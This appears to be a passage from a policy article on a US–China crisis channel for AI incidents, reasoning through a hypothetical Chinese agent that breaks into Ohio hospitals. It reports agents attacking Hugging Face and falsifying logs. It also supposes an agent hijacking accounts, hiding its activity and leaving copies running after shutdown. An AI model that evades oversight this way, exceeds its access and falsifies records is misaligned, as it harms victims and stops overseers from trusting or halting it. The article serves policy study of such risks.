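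A warning would be much stronger evidence of an accident if it came before the victim noticed anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials would otherwise think an accident and an attack equally likely. A government might send such an early warning in 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, since attackers usually want surprise. The warning would then raise the probability of an accident from 50% to 92%. Once the hospitals have complained, a government has almost nothing to lose by claiming an accident. If it would do so after 95% of accidents and 75% of attacks, the same message would raise the probability only to 56%.

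China could also help by listing the accounts the agent had taken over, saying when the developer shut it down, and handing over the key that unlocks the records. American engineers could compare the list with their own logs and try the key within minutes. An attacker could provide all this too, but giving up the key would undo the attack. The 1971 duty to make a stray weapon harmless similarly requires an action as well as an explanation.

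An honest warning could still be wrong. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. If the Chinese agent also falsified its logs, its developer might tell Beijing that the agent had stopped while copies were still running in Ohio. American officials would then see the damage spread after China had said it was over, and could easily conclude that China had lied. The first message should therefore state what the developer hasn't yet confirmed.

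A dishonest government could use the channel to mislead. It might admit to the hospital intrusion to distract investigators from a second one at a power company. It could also ask for American logs "to help find the fault" and use them to learn which of its methods the Americans can detect. American officials could guard against this by answering narrow questions first and releasing logs only if they were needed for the repair.

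China would also take risks by reporting the accident, because it would reveal that one of its developers had an agent able to break into a hospital group, and perhaps which flaw the agent had used. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chan would start with "selective sharing", in which the two sides discuss limited or already public information about incidents before negotiating detailed rules, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

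If China sent no warning, American officials shouldn't infer much from that. The developer might not have noticed the incident, or a criminal in another country might be running a Chinese model. American officials would need to be able to ask China whether the system was Chinese, as the 1971 agreement allowed for nuclear incidents, and get an answer the same night.

Even a prompt and truthful answer would explain only one event. The agent might have reached Ohio by accident but come from a programme to build cyberweapons.

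### Would Beijing use it?

Past experience gives reason to doubt that China would use the channel in a crisis. According to War on the Rocks, the United States and China have negotiated several crisis links, but Beijing rarely uses them. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

China may have a stronger interest in this channel. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing fears American companies will build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. That fear gives Beijing a reason to want rules about cyberattacks and crisis communication. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from a research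 centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that the May summit helped make the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. He believes the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely, but thinks official talks matter because they show that China's leaders have approved the discussion.

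Experts from both countries have already practised together. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes an unofficial meeting in Dubai in November 2025, co-organised by a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. More than 30 people discussed how to rank AI risks and what each side means by "loss of control", and worked through scenarios, including some in which AI systems behaved inconsistently. Officials could run a similar exercise on a case like the Ohio hospitals, which would also show whether the other government responds in the middle of the night.
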